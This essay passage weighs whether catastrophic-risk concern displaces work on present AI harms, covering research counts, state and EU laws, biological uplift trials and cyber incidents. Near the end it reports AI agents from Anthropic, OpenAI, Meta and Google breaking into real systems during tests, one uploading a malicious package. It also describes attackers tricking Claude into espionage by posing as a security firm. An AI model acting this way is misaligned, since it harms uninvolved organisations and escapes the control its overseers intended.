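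However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own account weakens the case for displacement. The break-ins received little coverage before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have caused that. They offer a more ordinary explanation: hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people. An attack by autonomous agents is also the kind of danger that cyber thresholds are meant to catch. Even if Coxon's warning did draw attention away from the break-ins, it drew attention away from evidence about catastrophic risk, rather than from harms such as wrongful arrest or fraud.

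Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or the advance of technology as the country's most important problem. Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few put it ahead of other issues. Since AI gets so little public attention overall, most of the attention that its present harms lack has probably gone to subjects other than AI.

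### What researchers study and companies test

Studies of research output disagree about whether catastrophe dominates, largely because they count different things. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. They found 2,666 papers, plus another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. Of the eight types of risk they sorted these into, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when someone has mislabelled its training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

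The review concludes that AI safety is a much broader field than the public argument about extinction suggests. That is a fair description of the journals, but the method favoured this result. The search terms included "robust", which finds papers on robustness, but not "bias" or "fairness". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review also excluded papers that applied to only one narrow use of AI, so the research it covers, such as work on mislabelled data, does not necessarily help the victim of a false arrest. The review shows that fear of extinction had not taken over peer-reviewed safety research by 2023, but it does not show that this research was about present harms.

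In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by the most influential organisations: five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability. The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while academics did nearly all the work on ethics and bias.

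The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to the risks of products in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found 67 such papers from the companies (4% of their output) and 217 from the universities (6%). None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to an ideology of existential risk. They trace alignment research to philosophers who worried about improbable but enormous disasters, and argue that this led companies to see the danger in the model itself rather than in the product built around it. The history is plausible, but the study cannot separate the two causes, and its numbers are stronger evidence for commercial incentives. The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers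 on generative AI, and about 84% of those papers had nothing to do with safety or reliability. If another subject displaced research on deployed products, the most obvious candidate is the work of building better models.

The universities don't sell chatbots, yet they did only slightly better, at 6%, which suggests that a third cause matters too. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely see them. A university department that lost all interest in extinction would still lack the data to study how a chatbot affects its users.

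Alignment work is also an imperfect sign of concern about catastrophe. The methods that researchers developed to align models helped make chatbots useful by training them to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A company might therefore fund that work without being concerned about extinction.

What companies test before a release is closer to the dispute over thresholds. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for what it disclosed on seven subjects:

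- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A score of 0 meant the report did not evaluate the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned labour conditions.

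Reporting on some of these subjects has also declined. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias has been more erratic. Its average was 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the third. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

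The decline came while companies were writing their first frontier safety frameworks, so a critic could reasonably suspect a connection. The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who gave other explanations. One said companies downplayed bias "given the current political climate". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and companies did not want to look bad. A third explanation was that companies often ran an evaluation only if it helped sell the product, affected the business directly or was required by regulators. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to fear for the company's reputation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* similarly observes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands.

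Ten interviews is a small sample, and the interviewees may not know how their employers divided their budgets. One interviewee at a nonprofit mentioned a lack of staff for social-impact tests, which could be a sign of displacement if staff had moved to other kinds of test. Reuel and colleagues could not check this because they excluded evaluations in areas such as biosecurity. Checking for displacement would require comparing the hours or money that the same company spent on weapons tests and bias tests over several years, but the companies have not published those figures.

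The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers both present and catastrophic harms. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The areas included current harms and existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven of the companies earned a higher grade for current harms than for existential safety, and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. Anthropic received a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D.

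This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies had neglected existing harms to prepare for catastrophe. But the two grades do not measure effort on the same scale. The current-harms grade relies heavily on models' performance in standard safety tests, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute concedes that it probably understates harms such as deaths, chatbot-related psychosis and environmental damage. Companies may also get low grades for existential safety simply because nobody knows how to achieve it. The index therefore supports the modest conclusion that companies are doing too poorly on catastrophic risk for their work on it to explain their failures elsewhere.

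### What American states have passed

Very few American AI laws deal with frontier models, whereas most should if concern about catastrophe dominated legislators' attention. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) cites a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which found that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. That was slightly fewer than the 121 they had enacted by the same date in 2025.

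Other trackers reach different totals because they define AI laws differently and stop counting at different times. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from a firm that monitors state legislatures, uses a total of 144 for 2025. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), from an advocacy group, counts 84 in 27 states in the first half of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* sorts bills by how they regulate AI, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that represents start-ups, tracks bills on chatbots. The categories in the table overlap, so the rows should not be added together.

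| Subject | State laws | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Duties on private companies, any subject | 28 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Particular uses of AI, especially in health | 9 | 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Frontier models | 2 (California and New York) | 2025 | MultiState |
| Chatbots | at least 12 | 2026 | Engine |
| Frontier models | 1 (Illinois) | 2026 | Transparency Coalition |

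Nearly half of the AI laws passed in 2025 were about deepfakes, and many of those dealt with sexual images made without consent. Less than 2% were frontier laws. In 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, more than on any other AI subject. Those that passed include protections for children and procedures for users who talk about harming themselves.

A critic could object that counting laws gives the states too much credit, because a law that binds the largest AI companies matters more than one that adds a clause to the criminal code. The objection has some merit. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier MultiState tally, found that 110 of the 136 laws enacted by then placed no duty on private developers or on the businesses that use their products. Most of the 110 punished individuals for particular acts or let victims sue them. One, in Utah, only clarified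 that existing fraud law covers fraud committed with AI. The frontier laws, by contrast, require companies to publish documents and report incidents for as long as they remain in business.

But the states also put duties on companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Even if the 28 laws that did so include both frontier laws of 2025, the other 26 dealt with something else. The chatbot laws of 2026 go further. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes bills on chatbots, health and algorithmic pricing becoming more popular while legislators paid closer attention to frontier models. If these subjects had been competing for a fixed amount of legislative time, more attention to one should have meant less for the other.

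The critics' best example of a retreat is the regulation of automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In 2024 Colorado passed the first general state law on AI, which was meant to prevent discrimination in such decisions. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), the legislature has since replaced it with a narrower law. Texas started with a draft much like Colorado's act in December 2024 but passed a law that is not a general one. During the same period, California's frontier law took effect more or less intact.

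The record in both states points to fear of regulation. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the original act while warning that it might hamper innovation. A month after the Texas draft appeared, President Trump issued an executive order that made deregulation a national priority. A rule for a few rich companies also draws less opposition than one that covers many employers. Colorado's act applied to a very large number of businesses, including those that screen job applications with software, whereas California's SB 53 applies to a few developers of the most capable models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the California bill was designed to spare smaller providers.

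Some of those rich companies have even supported frontier laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one in 2026, even though it requires outside audits from 2028. Such support makes it easier to pass a law about catastrophe than one about hiring, which may explain part of the contrast between California and Colorado. It would amount to displacement only if legislators had dropped something else in exchange for the frontier laws. Connecticut did not treat frontier laws as an alternative to other protections. Its 74-page act of 2026 covers chatbots, children, employment decisions and the labelling of AI-made content.

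### Europe's postponement and Britain's new name

The European Union is a closer match to what the critics describe. Most of the AI Act was due to apply on 2 August 2026, including rules for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that spring that European negotiators had agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend and simplify the act. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

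The duties for general-purpose models, which include the rules on systemic risk, had applied since August 2025, and their dates did not change. Legislators postponed the part of the act that deals most directly with discrimination and wrongful decisions but left the part that deals with catastrophe in force. A job applicant in Europe might well see this as concern about catastrophe displacing concern about present harm.

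When the European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, it said the changes would make European companies more competitive and that the technical standards they needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. Neither reason concerned catastrophic risk. That July, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. If concern about catastrophe had driven the change, nobody would have needed to lobby against both sets of rules. Timing also explains the difference in outcome, since the general-purpose rules took effect only a month after the companies' request, while the high-risk rules were still a year away.

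The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril suspected that talk of extinction had earlier helped weaken the act. The omnibus supports his broader suspicion that industry pressure affects which protections survive, but not his theory about talk of extinction.

The same amendment also addressed present harms by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Governments that had lost interest in present harm would hardly have added a prohibition to a package meant to reduce regulation. They seem to have distinguished between harms according to how much political opposition a rule would face, since few respectable businesses will defend a nudification app, while thousands use software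 to sort job applications.

Britain provides stronger evidence of displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The official announcement said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore kept the subjects that capability thresholds cover and expressly set aside bias, one of the critics' main concerns.

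The new institute gave up one kind of present harm, but its focus on security brought in others. The announcement also mentioned fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. This is close to what a House of Lords committee had wanted. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The near-term security risks it listed included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

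The timing suggests that politics mattered more than a new fear of catastrophe. British ministers talked most about catastrophe in 2023, when they founded the institute, and its early plans included tests of effects on society. More than a year later, a different government, which had made economic growth its priority, put bias aside. It announced the change three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and by then the word "bias" had become unwelcome in Washington. No document proves that ministers chose the new name to please the Trump administration, but displacement alone would not explain why the change came in 2025 rather than 2023.

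Even so, the episode shows how a catastrophic-risk agenda can help a government defend doing less about discrimination, whether or not fear of catastrophe is its reason for doing less. Ministers could describe a narrower mission as a more serious one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only to prevent certain kinds of catastrophe. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this would exclude other harms, such as fraud committed with AI.

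A bill can be narrow without taking protection away from anyone. Whether Anthropic's draft bill displaces concern about present harm depends mainly on which existing laws it would override. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, which are the main contents of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. On this description, the draft would replace state laws about catastrophe with a federal one and leave most laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring in place. If Congress passed it soon, the audits required by the Illinois law might never begin.

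The wording could change that. Some state chatbot laws also require companies to disclose how they handle dangers to users, and a company might argue that a broad federal ban on state "risk disclosures" covers those requirements too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals, so its effect on such laws is uncertain.

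Fear of catastrophe probably explains the bill's subject. Anthropic has warned about such risks for years, and the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts, the framework on which Anthropic based the draft covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

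Concern about catastrophe explains the bill's limits on government less well. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model, and the bill would forbid every other agency to act. Someone worried only about a runaway model would want a faster procedure, but this one would suit a company that wanted protection from arbitrary orders. Anthropic had reason to want that protection, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic published its framework that month, so the suspension may have confirmed a preference it already had.

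The proposal to override state law also fits commercial interest, since a developer would rather comply with one set of rules than with three or more. Technology groups generally make this argument, while most Democrats in Congress resist weakening the state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with the draft if the draft counts as strong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Mother Jones noted that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

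Other federal proposals threaten laws on present harm more directly. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would suspend some state laws on AI development for three years but leave much state law intact. President Trump's executive order of late 2025 was broader. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and its stated purpose was to promote innovation and American competitiveness. That order threatens state laws on chatbots or hiring more than any rule about biological weapons does.

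## Have the dangers the thresholds describe arrived?

Even if concern about catastrophe diverts little from work on present harms, it may be misplaced if the dangers behind the thresholds are as speculative as critics often say. "Speculative" could mean that general-purpose models lack a dangerous ability, that they have it but nobody has misused it, or that no misuse has yet done enough harm to reach a severity floor. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a model might be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but years could pass before anyone asked it to, and the first person to ask might still fail.

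Researchers still disagree about whether AI has the dangerous biological abilities that the thresholds describe. For cyberattacks, both the ability and its misuse are documented, and the dispute is mainly about how much damage they have done.

### Trials of novices with language models

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran one of the early controlled tests of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model available in summer 2023. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement that chance could explain, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos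 and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) cautioned against treating such early results as conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 teams of three people. A sample that small can detect a model that greatly improves every plan, but will usually miss one that improves only a few.

Researchers have since run larger trials on newer models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 in which Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, put people with almost no laboratory experience to work for eight weeks. That December, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a small pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran on its own staff. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In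 Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Scale AI, a company that tests models, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave novices problems to solve on a computer. In the largest trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers had people write attack plans in all four CBRN fields.

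| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | Material uplift in radiological plans only |

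Active Site's trial deserves the most weight as evidence on physical skill. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a laboratory stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

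Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were useful.

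The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It therefore provides evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but little evidence about a moderate one. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and they had only eight weeks, while a patient attacker could take longer.

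Before the results, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of novices with models and 12% of novices without them would complete the core tasks. Novices in both groups did worse than predicted, and the expected advantage from the models did not appear.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, later re-examined the result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task required people to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method of joining them before doing any work by hand. The original study had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, of whom 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

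Bad advice from the models had misled many participants before their lack of practical skill could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that new trials could show more uplift, but they did not repeat the experiment on people, so this prediction about laboratory work is untested.

Models already help novices a great deal with problems that need no laboratory. Zhang and colleagues let novices consult several models and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were.

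Novices using AI models often did worse than the models alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about failed experiments. Leading virologists averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. The models could evidently have given the novices some of the knowledge, but the novices did not know how to get it or when to trust it.

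In Amazon's trial, experts scored the attack plans without knowing which people had used a model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with a model and when they used one to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Biological plans showed the least uplift. The experts' average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver a weapon was lowest for biological plans, at 7%, compared with 23% for radiological plans.

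Amazon's result is awkward for developers that concentrate on biology, as OpenAI does. OpenAI bases that focus on how severe each kind of attack could be, so the result does not refute its reasoning, but it does show that a model can help most in a field other than the one with the worst possible outcome. Amazon used the findings to retrain its unreleased model and strengthen its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

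Researchers disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against these dangers. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mostly affects digital work, and that laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a live virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to harm needs only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn.

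RAND has also published a much more pessimistic view than that of its 2024 study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments relying on the skill barrier are falsely reassuring. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. The case shows what a determined amateur can do, but a bomb-maker does not have to keep a pathogen alive and able to spread.

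Biology trials so far suggest that models can supply knowledge that novices would struggle to find or understand, but nobody has shown that models reliably enable novices to complete the physical work. None of the four recent trials tested experienced biologists in a laboratory, although Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete beginners because they ask better questions. Specialised tools add a different kind of ability because they can design proteins and genomes.

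### Safeguards adopted in doubt

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. According to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. This does not establish that the models have that ability. Critics can read it as marketing, and defenders can read it as an admission that the danger is real.

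Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and it adds safeguards because it cannot rule this out. In four cases out of five, the safeguards will protect against something the model could not do. Adding them may still be right, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than an epidemic. But they show only that the company was unsure, so they should not be cited as proof of the danger. OpenAI itself says it has treated models as crossing a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence that it has occurred".

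Anthropic made such a decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with the model did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision, though chance can strongly affect results in groups that small. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule out the relevant uplift and released the model under stronger protection.

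In June 2026, Anthropic said that it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic judged that the newer model does have this ability. That is a stronger claim than saying the ability could not be ruled out, although it still depends on tests that stop short of making a weapon.

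Anthropic's next threshold covers new weapons, and a model would have to replace rare expert talent to reach it. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic again placed its latest model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic now says fairly plainly that its models have the ability described by the previous threshold, and it has begun to express doubt that they fall short of this one.

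Safeguards have a downside even when the danger turns out to be small. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber filters on Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, will block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin. Safeguards may also let dangerous requests through. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses from the models of 2025. Most of them used models older than Claude Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about the stronger safeguards that followed.

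### No confirmed biological attack

Nobody appears to have carried out a successful biological attack with the help of a language model. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* found no real attack enabled by AI. That October, Stephen Casper, the computer scientist behind the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, told the Harvard Gazette that there had been no major biological or chemical incident. Harm of this kind has therefore not reached California's threshold of 50 casualties, let alone OpenAI's threshold of thousands.

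Some people appear to have tried to use AI models to cause the harms the thresholds describe. Casper mentioned a case in India in which people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. Barrett, describing Anthropic's September report, also mentioned users who sought help with deadly pathogens. These cases are misuse, but they do not show that the models gave good advice or that the users could have acted on it. Casper said that nobody knows how capable the models would be if someone drew out their full abilities.

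The absence of an attack in the short time since developers tightened their safeguards is little evidence about the risk, since even fifty years without one would barely help tell whether a low or a high estimate was right. It also can't show whether the safeguards prevented anything, because successful biological attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed, as Transformer notes.

Critics are right that the biological catastrophe the thresholds describe has not happened. But the evidence doesn't support their claim that AI's ability to help cause one is also hypothetical, at least for the part of that ability that consists of knowledge and advice.

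### Agents that broke into real systems

The cyber thresholds describe dangers already seen outside the laboratory. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said it had detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got into a few of the targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

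Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They had persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

This was misuse by the kind of attacker that developers worry about, and it came close to the middle cyber tier that OpenAI published six months later. But Anthropic reported no deaths and no billion-dollar loss. Even a loss of that size might not have met California's definition of a catastrophic risk, because people made the main decisions.

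The break-ins of 2026 involved less human direction and no malicious user. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had given the models internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it.

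Anthropic concluded that the faulty setup did not fully excuse the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in those four cases, which did not include a separate one reported by British government testers. Partly because of the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

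Other companies had similar failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a break-in. The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September.

These cases fit better under loss of control than under misuse by hackers, since the companies running the tests wanted none of the victims attacked. Many critics found loss of control the hardest category to believe, and these cases are a mild form of it. The models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had set, but on the wrong targets, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they had formed a purpose of their own.

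The incidents do settle the question of ability, since a model that breaks into a working company by accident can presumably help someone do so deliberately. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had met the company's highest cyber threshold, which supports this. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far better than people at persistent attacks and finding flaws, and that models might not need to be much more powerful for large groups of agents to attack important infrastructure.

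The harm has been modest by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the summer's break-ins did no known harm to ordinary people. An organisation that an agent broke into still had to investigate and repair the damage, but no published account puts the cost near $1 billion.

### More software flaws, and more of them exploited

AI can increase the danger of cyberattacks by finding more of the flaws that attackers use, even if it doesn't run the attacks itself. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

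The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed constant at 1.4%, but the total number of flaws was much larger. If researchers recorded fewer than 50,000 in 2025, as the comparison implies, attackers would have exploited fewer than 700 of them. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400, so attackers would have exploited about twice as many different flaws in less than eleven months as in the year before.

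That does not mean the damage doubled, because some flaws let an attacker take over a million computers while others affect a program that hardly anyone uses. The figures also do not include how many attackers used AI. And part of the increase consists of flaws that defenders found in time to fix.

The flaws in PHP that came to light in October 2026 show how narrow that advantage can be. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit it and reported two critical flaws. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily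 restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

Five days after the release, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported that attackers had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had left open. Models had helped find a danger to much of the web, and defenders seem to have contained it. The episode is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws. It is also evidence that this ability does not necessarily lead directly to disaster, because the outcome depended on who found the flaws and how fast others repaired them.

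### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that American investigators blamed North Korea. The loss was more than six times the $1 billion minimum in California's law and OpenAI's governance framework. AI had a part in the theft, but it is much less clear whether this was the first AI catastrophe of the kind the thresholds describe.

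Binance's investigation, as Futurism described it in November, found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only novelty in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. He saw the change as the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's.

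OpenAI counts a harm of this size if a model "will materially contribute" to it, but its framework does not define how large or necessary the contribution must be. One test is whether the theft would have succeeded without the hijacked tool. The tool was essential if it gave the thieves access they could not have obtained in any other way, even if every other step was familiar, but not if it only saved them a few days. Segal's remark does not show which was the case, because whether a step is new does not determine whether it was necessary.

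A less absolute test would measure how much the tool increased the thieves' chance of success. If that chance were 50% without the tool and 80% with it, the tool would account for an expected loss of 30% of $6.3 billion, or about $1.9 billion. An increase of 16 percentage points would be enough to reach $1 billion. Nobody has published an estimate of the real increase, but by this test a modest contribution to a very large theft could be material.

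Other parts of California's definition are harder to meet. The law concerns frontier models, and it is unclear from published accounts whether one powered Binance's tool. The theft also probably involved too much human oversight to qualify, since people spent months planning it and conducting fake interviews. So although the Binance case exceeds the law's size threshold, it is probably not the kind of event the legislature had in mind.

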